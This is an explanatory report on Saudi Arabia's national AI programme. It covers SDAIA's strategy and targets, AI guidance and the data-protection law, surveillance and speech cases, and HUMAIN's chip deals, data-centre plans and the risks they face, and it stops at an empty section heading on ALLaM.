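# Saudi Arabia's national AI programme: SDAIA, HUMAIN and access to American chips

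## What is Saudi Arabia trying to achieve with AI, and who is in charge?

Saudi Arabia wants to use its large supplies of cheap energy, empty land and state capital to build an AI industry. This is part of Vision 2030, the plan that Mohammed bin Salman, now crown prince and prime minister, launched in 2016 to make the economy less dependent on oil. Two state bodies carry out most of the programme. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), created in 2019, sets strategy, writes rules and runs government data systems. HUMAIN, a state-owned company that the crown prince launched in May 2025, builds data centres and AI models.

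A programme of this kind is commonly called "sovereign AI", meaning a country's effort to have AI data centres, models, data and skills under its own control. Countries pursue it because depending on AI rented from abroad carries risks: a foreign government can cut off access, citizens' data may fall under foreign law, and models trained mostly on English text may handle the country's own language badly. Saudi Arabia cannot remove these risks with money alone, because the most advanced AI chips are American and need an export licence, which is permission from the US Commerce Department to ship a controlled item to a given buyer.

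The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), first designed to draw images for video games, which requires doing simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Training and running a large AI model requires the same kind of arithmetic, on thousands of GPUs working together in a building that supplies electricity and removes heat. The industry measures these buildings by the electrical power they can use, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW), because a chip count becomes outdated with each new generation, while the power supply takes years to build and limits how many chips can run. A top-end GPU, with its share of cooling and networking, uses roughly two kilowatts, so one megawatt can run about 500 of them.

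Saudi Arabia has built only a small part of the computing capacity it plans. In September 2026, Abdullah Alswaha, the minister of communications and information technology, courted AI companies in Silicon Valley with an offer of computing power, capital and access to markets. Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026) put the planned capacity at more than 14 GW, roughly thirty times what exists now. At a Microsoft event in Riyadh in 2026, Alswaha said the country had more than 440 MW of data-centre capacity, up from less than 80 MW, according to his ministry, MCIT.

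### SDAIA

King Salman founded SDAIA by royal order on 30 August 2019. Abdullah bin Sharaf Alghamdi is its president, and the crown prince chairs its board. SDAIA's *National Strategy for Data & AI* (2020) says the authority reports "directly to the highest authority in the Kingdom" and that very few bodies anywhere have such standing. Reporting without a minister in between helps SDAIA because much of its work is getting ministries to hand over their data and keep them in a common format. An agency under one of those ministries would have trouble making the others comply.

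SDAIA has three bodies under it. The National Information Center, which is older than SDAIA, hosts the government's data in a single national data bank, and its Estishraf unit analyses the data for decision-makers. The other two bodies were created on the same day as SDAIA. The National Data Management Office writes the standards and policies for data across government and checks that agencies follow them. The National Center for Artificial Intelligence carries out the AI strategy, coordinates research and develops AI systems.

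SDAIA sets the government's AI strategy and regulates data, including under the Personal Data Protection Law, the general privacy statute. It also runs state systems that residents use all the time, among them Nafath, the login for government services, and the services app Tawakkalna. It hosts the kingdom's international AI events as well. Its roles as regulator and operator are in tension, because it runs large databases and so partly supervises itself.

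### Who does what

SDAIA mostly leaves building the AI industry to others. Its spokesman, Saeed al-Shahrani, told the business daily الاقتصادية (Al-Eqtisadiah) in September 2026 that the authority concentrates on government bodies, governance, and policy and legislation, and that anyone who wants figures on companies' AI investment should ask the companies (*سدايا*, 2026). That answer is odd because SDAIA's own strategy contains a national investment target.

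The communications ministry is responsible for digital infrastructure and for attracting foreign technology firms, as Alswaha was doing in California. The Communications, Space and Technology Commission regulates telecoms operators and cloud providers. Most of the capital comes from the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the sovereign wealth fund, which owns 51% of HUMAIN. The oil company Aramco has held the other 49% since November 2026. HUMAIN has taken over ALLaM, the Arabic and English language model that SDAIA began.

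In practice, the roles of SDAIA, HUMAIN and the communications ministry overlap. HUMAIN is SDAIA's partner in organising the government's main AI summit, according to GCC Business News' *GAIN showcases Saudi Arabia’s AI vision at MWC Barcelona 2026*. In July 2026, the communications minister led the kingdom's delegation to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, a meeting about rules, and SDAIA's president went as a member, according to MCIT's *Saudi Arabia to Participate with Ministerial Delegation in Global AI Governance Dialogue* (2026).

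The crown prince heads the government and chairs both SDAIA, which writes the rules, and PIF, which invests, so he settles disputes between them. This arrangement probably speeds up decisions. It also means that the bodies responsible for meeting the national targets publish most of the figures on progress towards them.

### The 2020 strategy and its targets

Alghamdi unveiled the National Strategy for Data and AI in October 2020, at the first Global AI Summit in Riyadh. The strategy has three phases. Until 2025, AI was to serve the urgent needs identified in Vision 2030. By 2030, the country should have laid the foundations for an advantage in chosen niches. After 2030, it should compete as a leading user and exporter of AI, under a new strategy. The five priority sectors are education, government, healthcare, energy and mobility.

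In its national strategy, SDAIA called data "the oil of the 21st century" and listed what the kingdom had to offer: centralised government data, new cities such as NEOM as test sites, a young population, investment funds and some 420 million Arabic speakers worldwide. The list did not include cheap electricity, but six years later the kingdom leads its pitch to foreign companies with electricity and the chips it powers. The strategy sets no numerical target for data-centre capacity, the most expensive part of the programme.

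Most of the targets concern people and money. The best-known one, to be among the top 15 countries in AI by 2030, is not on the published list. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported it at the launch, and the research firm Oxford Business Group repeated it in 2025 along with the other targets. Indices of national AI strength weigh different factors, so whether Saudi Arabia places in the top 15 depends a good deal on which index officials choose.

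The newest figures on skills come from *SDAIA Leads Development Drive to Empower National Capabilities in Data and AI*, a 2026 text from the state news agency, SPA. The table lists these and other recent figures beside the most closely related targets.

| Target for 2030 | Recent related figure | Who produced it | Does it measure the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 countries in AI | First for women's empowerment in AI, third for encryption, privacy and security in AI | SDAIA's spokesman, in Al-Eqtisadiah | No: these are places in sub-rankings |
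| About 15,000 specialists and 5,000 experts | 14,495 specialists and experts trained | SDAIA, through SPA | Nearly: 72% of the combined number |
| About 40% of the workforce with basic data and AI skills | 1,563,983 citizens reached by training programmes | SDAIA, through SPA | No: a head count, not a share of the workforce |
| SAR 75 billion ($20 billion) of investment, 30 billion of it foreign | Government AI spending up about 56% from 2023 to 2024 | SDAIA's spokesman, in Al-Eqtisadiah | No: a growth rate for one kind of spending |
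| About 300 data and AI start-ups | Eight technology start-ups with unicorn status (worth $1 billion or more) | The communications ministry, MCIT | No: a few large firms, from all of technology |

The target for specialists is the only one that can be even roughly compared with results so far. It covers specialists in the workforce, whereas SDAIA counts people it has trained, some of whom may work in other fields or abroad. If most of them stayed in the field and in the country, the kingdom is on course to meet this target with four years to go.

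Published figures for basic AI skills training conflict. On 15 September 2026, Al-Eqtisadiah reported Al-Shahrani's figure of just over 120,000 trainees towards a goal of one million Saudis. The same day, *40 برنامجًا أكاديميًا للذكاء الاصطناعي منذ بداية العام*, on the news site Akhbaar24, reported that SDAIA's president had announced that 1.2 million people had completed SAMAI, the national AI training programme. It looks as though a zero was dropped from the smaller figure, because the two differ by a factor of ten and the larger fits better with SPA's 1.56 million for all programmes, but this is a guess. The correct figure determines whether SDAIA has passed its goal or reached only about 12% of it.

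The strategy also aims for a top-20 place for scientific publications, a top-10 place for open data and "high maturity" of legislation, which it does not quantify. It commits SDAIA to having government bodies publish their data by default from 2025, except where security, data protection or privacy prevents it. In June 2025 the national open-data portal held more than 11,000 datasets from 289 organisations. That is a sizeable collection, but the count does not show how much data those organisations withhold.

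### Research and training

A top-20 ranking for publications depends on universities, above all the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), the country's main research university. In 2021 KAUST hired Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, to direct its AI Initiative. He is best known for the long short-term memory network, a design that was for years the standard tool for speech recognition and machine translation. Hiring an established researcher from abroad is the quick way to build a research reputation, but the strategy also calls for local experts and for incentives to keep them in the country after they graduate.

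SDAIA's SAMAI course is presumably short, since more than a million people can finish it, and it aims for familiarity with AI more than expertise. Its second phase, in partnership with 11 ministries, teaches civil servants to use AI tools in their jobs, and SDAIA has separately trained more than 278 government leaders. Universities and other institutions have started more than 40 academic AI programmes since the beginning of 2026, which the government named the Year of Artificial Intelligence. In November, SDAIA added a scheme of seminars, workshops and consultations with universities across the country, as Hassan (2026) reported for Arab News in *SDAIA launches Year of Artificial Intelligence initiative in universities*. The degree programmes are the most likely to produce specialists, but because they are new, their first graduates will mostly finish close to the 2030 deadline.

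### Summits and diplomacy

The first objective in the 2020 strategy is to make the kingdom a global hub for AI by holding a yearly summit in Riyadh. The Global AI Summit, known as GAIN, has instead met every second year, in 2020, 2022 and 2024, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia to host fourth Global AI Summit in 2026* (2025). Alghamdi presented the strategy at the first summit.

The fourth Global AI Summit was due on 15–17 September 2026. SDAIA had promoted it with a pavilion at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, but in early August, less than six weeks before the opening, it moved the summit to 7–9 September 2027. The official reason, reported in Arab News' *SDAIA reschedules fourth Global AI Summit to September 2027* (2026), was a shared request from international partners for more consultation on the programme, given how fast AI was developing. Riyadh could still host a large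 AI event, since another went ahead there in the week originally planned for the summit.

That gathering was the fourth Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, which Saudi Arabia hosted jointly with UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, on 14–17 September. Organisers invited representatives of 194 countries and expected about 1,200 participants. On 15 September, participants in a closed ministerial session co-chaired by SDAIA's president adopted a joint declaration. According to allAfrica's *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (2026), they called for closer international cooperation, more UNESCO help for governments drafting national AI strategies, and special attention to developing countries, particularly in Africa, that lack computing infrastructure. The reported text does not oblige signatories to spend money, change a law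 or submit to inspection.

The declaration is based on UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI (GFEAI) 2026* (2026), an announcement from IRCAI, a research centre that helped organise the forum's academic workshop, reports that 193 countries adopted the recommendation. A UNESCO recommendation does not bind states either. Its influence comes from the number of governments that support it and from their reports on how they apply it.

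Saudi Arabia's earlier work with UNESCO produced a permanent institution, the International Center for AI Research and Ethics (ICAIRE). It is based in Riyadh and is a Category 2 centre, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia to Host Fourth UNESCO Global Forum*, which cites SPA. Category 2 centres work under UNESCO's auspices but are not legally part of it, and the host country normally pays for them. ICAIRE can convene researchers and co-sign documents with UNESCO, and did both at the September forum, but it cannot set rules for other states or for Saudi Arabia. SDAIA's president also met UNESCO's director-general, Khaled El-Enany, in Geneva in July to discuss ethical policies for AI, according to Arab News' *Saudi, UNESCO officials discuss AI cooperation* (2026).

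In these bodies, the kingdom argues for shared principles and national discretion. Alghamdi said at the forum's opening ceremony that countries should start from common principles and then fit their policies to their own priorities and cultures, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026). Many governments would agree with this position, partly because it lets each of them, including the Saudi government, decide what the principles require at home.

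## What rules apply to AI and personal data, and do they restrain the state?

Saudi Arabia has no AI-specific law and has announced no plan to pass one, according to *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a guide by the law firm CMS. SDAIA publishes non-binding guidance instead. The main binding statute is the Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL), which covers an AI system whenever it handles information about identifiable people. The PDPL places real duties on companies but restrains the state much less, because public bodies have wide exemptions and the regulator is itself one of the largest holders of government data.

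### Voluntary guidance

SDAIA issued the second version of its AI Ethics Principles in 2023. The seven principles are fairness, privacy and security, humanity (respect for human rights and cultural values), social and environmental benefit, reliability and safety, transparency, and accountability. The document also sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. Systems with little or no risk, such as spam filters, face no restrictions, while those with limited risk should follow the principles. High-risk systems should also pass checks before and after launch. The principles rule out systems that pose an unacceptable risk to people's safety, livelihood or rights, such as social scoring. The EU's AI Act has a similar scale but, unlike SDAIA's document, backs its bans with fines.

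Organisations mostly check themselves. Those that adopt the principles must appoint a Responsible AI Officer and an AI System Assessor, and can register with SDAIA to earn compliance badges, according to Legalcommunity MENA's *Saudi Arabia's AI Ethics Principles 2.0*. Baker McKenzie's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles 2.0* adds that SDAIA may measure how committed an organisation is and recommend improvements. There appears to be little penalty for poor compliance beyond losing a badge.

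SDAIA has two guidelines on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound. The version for the public covers bias, false answers and reliability. The version for government is stricter and requires officials to keep restricted data out of these tools and a person to review every output. As CMS points out, guidelines like these are not binding unless they are linked to an enforceable law such as the PDPL.

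In its guidelines on deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images, video or audio, SDAIA warns about impostor scams, manipulation of people's images without consent, and propaganda. It asks developers to add watermarks and creators to get consent. SDAIA consulted on a draft in September and October 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened Consultation on SDAIA Deepfakes Guidelines*. It published the guidelines a year before Arab News' *SDAIA issues deepfakes guidelines to regulate responsible AI use* (2026) appeared, so they are less new than recent coverage suggests.

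### The 2026 risk framework

Saudi Arabia has a National AI Risk Management Framework for government agencies and companies, which Elshaeri (2026) reported in September 2026 in *Saudi Arabia strengthens AI governance with unified risk framework*. Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations* dates it to April, while Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority adopted National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* gives 14 July, the day Akhbaar24 covered the launch. Akhbaar24 described it as a guidance reference. The consultancy DGA Group also classes it as non-binding in *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026), but expects binding rules to follow eventually.

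The framework sets out five phases. An organisation first describes its system, the data it uses and how much control people keep over it. It then lists the risks under seven headings, which include bias, privacy, misinformation and harmful use such as spying. After scoring each risk, it decides whether to avoid it, reduce it, shift part of it to someone else or accept it. Monitoring, the last phase, continues for as long as the system runs.

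The score is likelihood multiplied by impact, each on a scale of 1 to 4. A "rare" event has less than a 1% chance of happening in a year and scores 1 for likelihood, while a "near-certain" one has at least a 50% chance and scores 4. Scores of 1–2 count as low, 3–6 as medium, 8–12 as high and 16 as catastrophic. A weakness of this method is that a rare event with catastrophic impact, such as a threat to public safety, scores 1 × 4 = 4, which is only medium. At a 40% yearly chance, the same disaster scores 3 × 4 = 12, which is still high rather than catastrophic.

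The framework's appendix gives a worked example of a government agency whose staff use a language model to draft internal reports. The system handles no sensitive data, and a person checks everything it writes. Gowling WLG counts eight risks in the example, all rated medium. A worked example of a system that makes decisions about people, such as one that flags travellers at a border, would be more useful.

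SDAIA has drafted a stricter Responsible AI Policy, which would cover public bodies, companies, charities and individuals and require developers to embed watermarks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation on draft Responsible AI*. The consultation closed on 3 May 2026. It is unclear whether the policy is final. DGA Group listed it in July among policies already issued, but Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Responsible AI Policy* still lists it at the consultation stage.

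### The Personal Data Protection Law

Saudi Arabia enacted its Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL) by royal decree on 16 September 2021, amended it in March 2023 and brought it into force on 14 September 2023, according to Saudi Gazette's *Personal Data Protection Law and its executive regulations come into force* (2023). Full enforcement began on 14 September 2024.

The *Personal Data Protection Law* requires organisations to have a person's consent to process their data, unless the law provides an exception (official English text hosted by the investment ministry, MISA, 2025). People can ask what an organisation holds about them, get a copy, correct it and have it destroyed when the organisation no longer needs it. Organisations must collect as little data as possible, keep it secure, assess the impact of their products on privacy and report breaches. The law also applies to foreign companies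 that process the data of people living in the kingdom.

Read strictly, the PDPL would make it difficult for AI developers to train models on Saudi social media posts without careful filtering. The law allows organisations to collect publicly available data without approaching the person concerned, but it does not list public availability as an exception to consent. A developer would probably have to rely on the exception for "legitimate interest", which excludes sensitive data, including information about health, ethnic origin, and religious and political belief. Social media posts contain a lot of this information.

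Sending personal data abroad is lawful for certain purposes, such as carrying out a contract with the person or serving the kingdom's interests. The transfer must not harm national security or include more data than necessary, and it must normally go to a place that protects data at least as well as the PDPL does. SDAIA judges whether a place meets that standard.

Most violations carry a warning or a fine of up to SAR 5 million ($1.3 million), which can double for repeat offenders. Disclosing sensitive data to harm someone or for personal gain is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, a fine of up to SAR 3 million, or both. Victims can also sue for compensation.

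SDAIA has started to use these powers. Its committees issued 48 decisions confirming violations in 2025, according to a state news agency text in Riyadh Daily, *Personal Data Protection Law Committees to Impose Penalties on Confirmed Violations*. The law firm Clyde & Co says in *Enforcement of the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law is live* (2026) that businesses in several sectors are receiving notifications and facing investigations. The daily Okaz reported what seems to be a later batch of decisions, with fines and warnings for marketing without explicit consent, failing to appoint a data protection officer and not reporting leaks within 72 hours.

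Neither announcement names an offender or gives the size of a fine, although the law allows a final decision to be published at the offender's expense. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether SDAIA has penalised any large company or any public body. The rules are still changing. Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and AI Authority closes consultation on proposed amendments* records a new consultation on the implementing regulation, opened on 6 October 2026.

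### Data embassies

The draft Global AI Hub Law of 2025 is meant to persuade foreigners to store data in Saudi data centres by letting them keep their own law. Despite its title, it has little to do with AI. Under the draft, a small country that wanted a copy of its tax and land records safe from war or flooding at home could sign a treaty with Saudi Arabia and store them in Riyadh. Its own law would apply to the records there, much as it does inside an embassy. Estonia has a similar arrangement in Luxembourg.

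The Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), which drafted the law, proposed three types of hub. The first is meant for countries, and the other two for large AI and cloud companies with customers around the world. Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law* compares the legal bases of the three hub types.

| Type of hub | Who would use it | Whose law governs the data | Who could order disclosure |
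|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government | That country's, under a treaty | That country's authorities |
| Extended | Customers of an AI or cloud company | The partner country's, under a treaty and a deal with the company | The partner country's courts |
| Virtual | Foreign customers of a provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia | The customer's home country's, for data handling | The home country's courts, with help from Saudi authorities |

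The virtual hub is the easiest to set up, because it needs no treaty, but it gives the weakest protection. The provider is a Saudi company under Saudi regulation, so enforcing a foreign court's order would depend on Saudi cooperation, which the draft provides for, according to O'Connell's *KSA*. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* notes that, for all three types, the draft keeps Saudi Arabia's power to protect its "safety, national security, and sovereignty". A foreign government would have to trust Riyadh to use this power sparingly.

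CST took comments on the draft law from 14 April to 14 May 2025. It had not been enacted when CMS reviewed it, and there is no sign that it has passed since.

### Exemptions and SDAIA's two roles

The draft hub law offers foreign governments some protection from the Saudi state, but the PDPL gives people living in the kingdom much less. For example, a security agency may collect a customer's records from a phone company without asking the customer, and the company may hand them over. If the purpose is security, the agency can also analyse the records without consent and refuse the customer's request to see them. The articles that permit these steps don't require a judge's approval, though another law might. In some cases "public interest" is sufficient justification, and the PDPL does not define that term.

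Other countries also exempt security agencies from parts of their privacy laws. The digital rights group SMEX (2022) compared the PDPL with the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, and noted the PDPL's security exemption for public bodies. The 2023 amendments kept that exemption. The GDPR does not cover national security either, but it requires independent regulators, and Saudi Arabia has no equivalent.

By 2020 SDAIA's national data bank held more than 80% of government datasets, according to DataGuidance. SDAIA also runs a cloud service for government. In 2020 it built the Tawakkalna app to issue permits during the pandemic curfew, and the following year residents needed the app to enter shops and offices. In June 2026 SDAIA published a policy that lets public bodies earn money from products made with government data, but not from selling the raw data, according to DGA Group. SDAIA now has to protect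 people's data while helping the government profit from it.

If someone accused SDAIA of breaking the PDPL, its own president would appoint the committee that hears the case, set the committee's rules and pay, and approve its decision. The losing side could appeal to a court, which is the main outside check. The committee may also lack the power to fine a public body. MISA's English text applies fines to persons with "a special natural or legal capacity", which makes little sense. The Arabic word translated as "special" can also mean "private". If it means "private" here, only private individuals and companies can be fined. A separate article leaves public bodies to discipline their own employees.

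SDAIA was meant to be the regulator for only the first two years, after which the National Data Management Office could take over, according to Baker McKenzie's *Regulators, Enforcement Priorities and Penalties*. That would change little, since the office is part of SDAIA.

### Online speech and surveillance

Critics of the government are most at risk from criminal law, which the PDPL does not change. Saudi courts have imprisoned people for social media posts under counter-terrorism law and the Anti-Cyber Crime Law of 2007, which Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) lists among the country's main data laws. In 2022 an appeals court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at the University of Leeds, to 34 years in prison over tweets supporting women's rights activists. Later rulings reduced the sentence, and she left prison in February 2025. In 2023 a court sentenced Mohammed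 al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher with few followers, to death for posts on X and YouTube. An appeals court overturned that sentence in 2024, and he then received a 30-year prison sentence.

Asked about al-Ghamdi's case on Fox News in September 2023, the crown prince confirmed the death sentence, said he was ashamed of it, and blamed bad laws that he was trying to change. He also said he could not tell a judge to ignore the law. The reductions in both sentences fit this account, but 30 years for posts that few people read is still extremely harsh.

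No public evidence shows that AI helped identify either of them. The best-documented methods of Saudi surveillance are older. In 2022 a US jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors also charged his colleague Ali Alzabarah, who had left for Saudi Arabia, with looking up private data from thousands of accounts. In 2018 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found Pegasus spyware on the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada, and linked the operator to Saudi Arabia. When newspapers published wider allegations about Pegasus in 2021, a Saudi official denied that the kingdom used such software to monitor communications.

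State apps can restrict people without any AI. In 2019 human rights groups criticised Absher, the interior ministry's services app, because men could use it to block women under their guardianship from travelling abroad, as the law then allowed. The ministry replied that the app served all of society, including women and the elderly, and accused critics of a campaign against it. In August that year the government allowed women over 21 to travel without a guardian's permission.

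The state openly uses AI to analyse video. SDAIA's Baseer platform monitors crowds at the holy sites in Mecca. Officials present it as a safety measure, and they have good reason to want one, since a crush during the 2015 pilgrimage killed more than 700 people by the official count. A 2022 law also requires security cameras in places such as hotels, shopping centres and hospitals. These cameras could track individuals if the authorities linked them to face recognition and identity records, but there is no public proof that they do so to find critics.

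The largest surveillance plans were for NEOM, the new region in the north-west. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported on planning documents for a city where cameras, drones and face recognition could track everyone. Joseph Bradley, who led NEOM's technology company, later said that residents would control their data through a consent system and could be paid for sharing it. Neither the surveillance plans nor the consent system has had a real test, because builders had completed only a small part of The Line, NEOM's planned linear city, by 2025.

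AI could still greatly reduce the labour that existing repression requires. An informer inside a company can look through a few thousand accounts, whereas a language model can read millions of Arabic posts and pick out the critical ones. Current models are good enough for this, but whether Saudi agencies use them this way is an open question. Under the PDPL's security exemptions, they would not have to tell the people affected.

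### Image laundering and the robot Sophia

Human rights groups say that Saudi Arabia uses prestigious events to distract from its record. Amnesty International made a similar criticism when Riyadh hosted the UN's Internet Governance Forum in December 2024 while people were in prison for what they had written online. The September 2026 forum on AI ethics is open to the same objection, because the UNESCO recommendation behind it says that governments should not use AI for mass surveillance. Officials describe such events as part of opening and diversifying the economy. When asked in 2023 about the similar charge of "sportswashing", the crown prince said he would continue if it added 1% to GDP. Both motives could be present, and the critics' case is strongest where an event lets the government claim to support a principle that its courts violate.

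In October 2017, the organisers of an investment conference in Riyadh announced that Saudi Arabia had granted citizenship to Sophia, a talking humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics of Hong Kong. The government's media office promoted this as a world first. The grant seems to have had no legal effect. The government published no decree giving the robot a citizen's rights or duties, and Saudi nationality law deals with human beings.

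Critics contrasted Sophia's citizenship with the treatment of women and migrant workers in Saudi Arabia. Sophia appeared on stage without a headscarf or a male guardian, at a time when Saudi women needed a guardian's permission to travel abroad. A Saudi woman married to a foreigner could not automatically pass her nationality to her children. Millions of migrant workers had almost no route to citizenship, and many needed their employer's consent to change jobs or leave the country. David Hanson, the robot's maker, replied that Sophia would use her new status to speak up for women's rights.

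## What has HUMAIN built, and who is paying for it?

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched HUMAIN on 12 May 2025, the day before President Trump arrived in Riyadh, and became its chairman. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, previously ran Aramco's digital subsidiary and the Japanese phone network Rakuten Mobile. The company's four lines of business are data centres, cloud computing, AI models, and applications for companies and government. By late 2026 it had a few working clusters of AI chips, a chatbot and several building sites. Most of the money it is publicly known to have secured comes from the Saudi state.

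### The chip deals

HUMAIN has signed deals with most of the large American suppliers of AI chips. The announced deals cover far more chips than are operating, and all of the deals depend on US export licences.

| Partner | Date | Size announced | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | May and November 2025 | Up to 500 MW over five years; later up to 600,000 GPUs in Saudi Arabia and the US over three years | 1.1 MW operating in September; up to 84 MW more planned |
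| AMD and Cisco | May and November 2025 | $10 billion and 500 MW over five years; later up to 1 GW by 2030 | One cluster operating, size undisclosed; up to 250 MW more planned from 2027 |
| AWS, Amazon's cloud business | May and November 2025 | More than $5 billion; later up to 150,000 AI chips | Planned |
| Qualcomm | May and October 2025 | 200 MW, starting in 2026 | 1,024 chips delivered |
| xAI, Elon Musk's AI company | November 2025 | A data centre of about 500 MW | Planned |

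The AMD cluster is probably the largest now working. AMD (2026) announced on 31 August that its MI355X GPUs were live in Saudi Arabia and serving customers, but did not say how many. Amin expects HUMAIN to install 13,000 AMD GPUs this year, according to Middle East AI News. At about two kilowatts each, they would use about 26 MW.

AMD's joint venture with Cisco and HUMAIN is well short of its original plan. AMD (2025) expected it to start operating in 2026 with a first phase of 100 MW. The next batch, of up to 250 MW, should start coming online in the second half of 2027. The partners say they can still reach 1 GW by 2030, but they would have to install most of it in the final three years.

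HUMAIN's Nvidia cloud is tiny. Ismail (2026) reported in *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia* that it had 1.1 MW of operating capacity in September 2026 and that customers were using more than 90% of it. One customer, the Ministry of Commerce, uses it for inspections, fraud detection and business registration. The high usage is a good sign, but roughly 500 GPUs are easy to fill, so it is weak evidence of demand for thousands of megawatts.

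In October 2026 HUMAIN announced an Nvidia expansion of up to 84 MW, or about 27,000 GPUs. According to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), HUMAIN plans to start installing 14 MW of Blackwell Ultra chips by the end of 2026, followed by 70 MW of newer Vera Rubin chips in 2027. An unnamed US customer would get 50 MW of the Vera Rubin chips, with a target date of June 2027, and HUMAIN's own cloud would get the other 20 MW that summer. Both Vera Rubin projects still need final agreements.

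Some of this expansion seems to have been planned earlier. In September HUMAIN already planned to expand its cloud to 35.1 MW by 2027, which is exactly the 1.1 MW in operation plus the 14 MW and 20 MW announced in October. If these are the same projects, only the American customer's 50 MW is new.

The gap is widest for Qualcomm. HUMAIN's first delivery was 1,024 AI 100 accelerators, an older chip than those in the 200 MW plan, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN deploys 1,024 Qualcomm AI 100 accelerators*. Even the most powerful version of that chip draws about 150 watts, so the whole delivery would need about 0.15 MW, excluding the servers. Adobe is the first global software company to use HUMAIN's Qualcomm systems and is moving its regional work on captioning data for AI there, according to Qualcomm's *Adobe Becomes First Global Software Company to Migrate AI Workloads* (2026).

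Amazon is also building a Saudi cloud region, a group of data centres for ordinary cloud customers. In 2024 it promised to invest more than $5.3 billion in the region, which is due to open in December 2026. In August, *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) described it as ready to launch in 2026. This project is separate from AWS and HUMAIN's plan to install 150,000 chips together.

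### Targets and building sites

HUMAIN's 2030 capacity target grew by more than half in two months. *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company planned 1.9 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. On 1 November, when Aramco completed its purchase of 49% of the company, the 2030 target was 3 GW. The owners did not explain the change, but Aramco's money and computing assets may account for part of it.

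All Saudi data centres, including those not built for AI, had 467 MW of capacity in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021. That is an average increase of less than 100 MW a year. To reach 3 GW by the end of 2030, HUMAIN alone would have to add more than 700 MW a year.

HUMAIN's main site is Al Sa'ad, a 24-square-kilometre campus in east Riyadh, where construction began in March 2026. HUMAIN says the first phase will deliver 1 GW in 2027 (Middle East AI News, 2026). That would be twice the data-centre capacity the entire country had at the start of this year, but the contracts made public so far are for much less. HUMAIN is building 250 MW with a Riyadh firm, Al Moammar Information Systems, under a 12-month contract worth an estimated $501 million. Data centres commonly cost around $10 million per megawatt, excluding chips, so that sum would probably cover only about a fifth of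 the work. HUMAIN has also agreed to a 250 MW data centre with Together AI, an American AI cloud company.

Another site is in NEOM, where the Saudi developer DataVolt has started building a planned 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon, the region's industrial city. HUMAIN is to develop 100 MW of the 360 MW first phase, and the partners expect the first 100 MW to be available in 2028 (Gad, 2026, *HUMAIN, DataVolt to develop 100MW of 360MW AI Data Center in NEOM*). In October 2026 the cloud company Nebius signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW there, according to Baxtel's *Data Center News*. A data centre is a more realistic project for NEOM than a city for millions of people, because it needs land and electricity but few residents.

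Separately, PIF and Google Cloud announced plans for an AI hub near Dammam, on the Gulf coast, in October 2024, and later valued the partnership at $10 billion. There is no sign that the hub has opened.

### Power, heat, customers and war

Saudi Arabia has plenty of empty land, its own gas and some of the world's cheapest solar power. But cheap electricity saves an AI company little compared with the price of its chips. A GPU that draws two kilowatts all year uses about 17,500 kilowatt-hours, so paying three cents less per kilowatt-hour saves about $525 a year on a chip that can cost $30,000 or more. The kingdom can help more by supplying a lot of power soon, since developers in the US and Europe often wait years for a grid connection.

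HUMAIN first has to build those connections, including substations and transmission lines for its new campuses. The campuses also need a lot of cooling, because summer temperatures in Riyadh often exceed 45°C. Evaporative cooling consumes water, much of which the kingdom has to desalinate. Sealed liquid systems need far less water, but their chillers use more electricity in such heat, which reduces the advantage of cheap power.

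Finding customers may be harder than either. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, whose report Hancock cites, sees room for growth because Saudi Arabia has 12 watts of data-centre capacity per person, against about 50 in the UAE and the US. But HUMAIN's 3 GW alone would come to more than 80 watts per person. Unless Saudis start using much more computing than Americans do today, the company will have to sell a large share of that capacity abroad.

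Foreign customers now have to consider war as well. In early March 2026, during the war between the US and Iran, drones hit two AWS data centres in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged another in Bahrain. AWS moved customers' work to other regions and warned that recovery would be "prolonged". According to Hancock, these were the first military attacks to directly disrupt a major US technology company's data centres.

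Saudi sites are also exposed to attack. In 2019 a drone and missile attack on Aramco's plant at Abqaiq briefly cut the country's oil output by about half. HUMAIN told Bloomberg that its timetable was on track despite the war. Customers can reduce their risk by keeping copies of their data and models elsewhere, but the owner of a damaged building cannot move the chips inside it, and lenders and insurers will probably charge for that risk.

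### ALLaM and HUMAIN Chat

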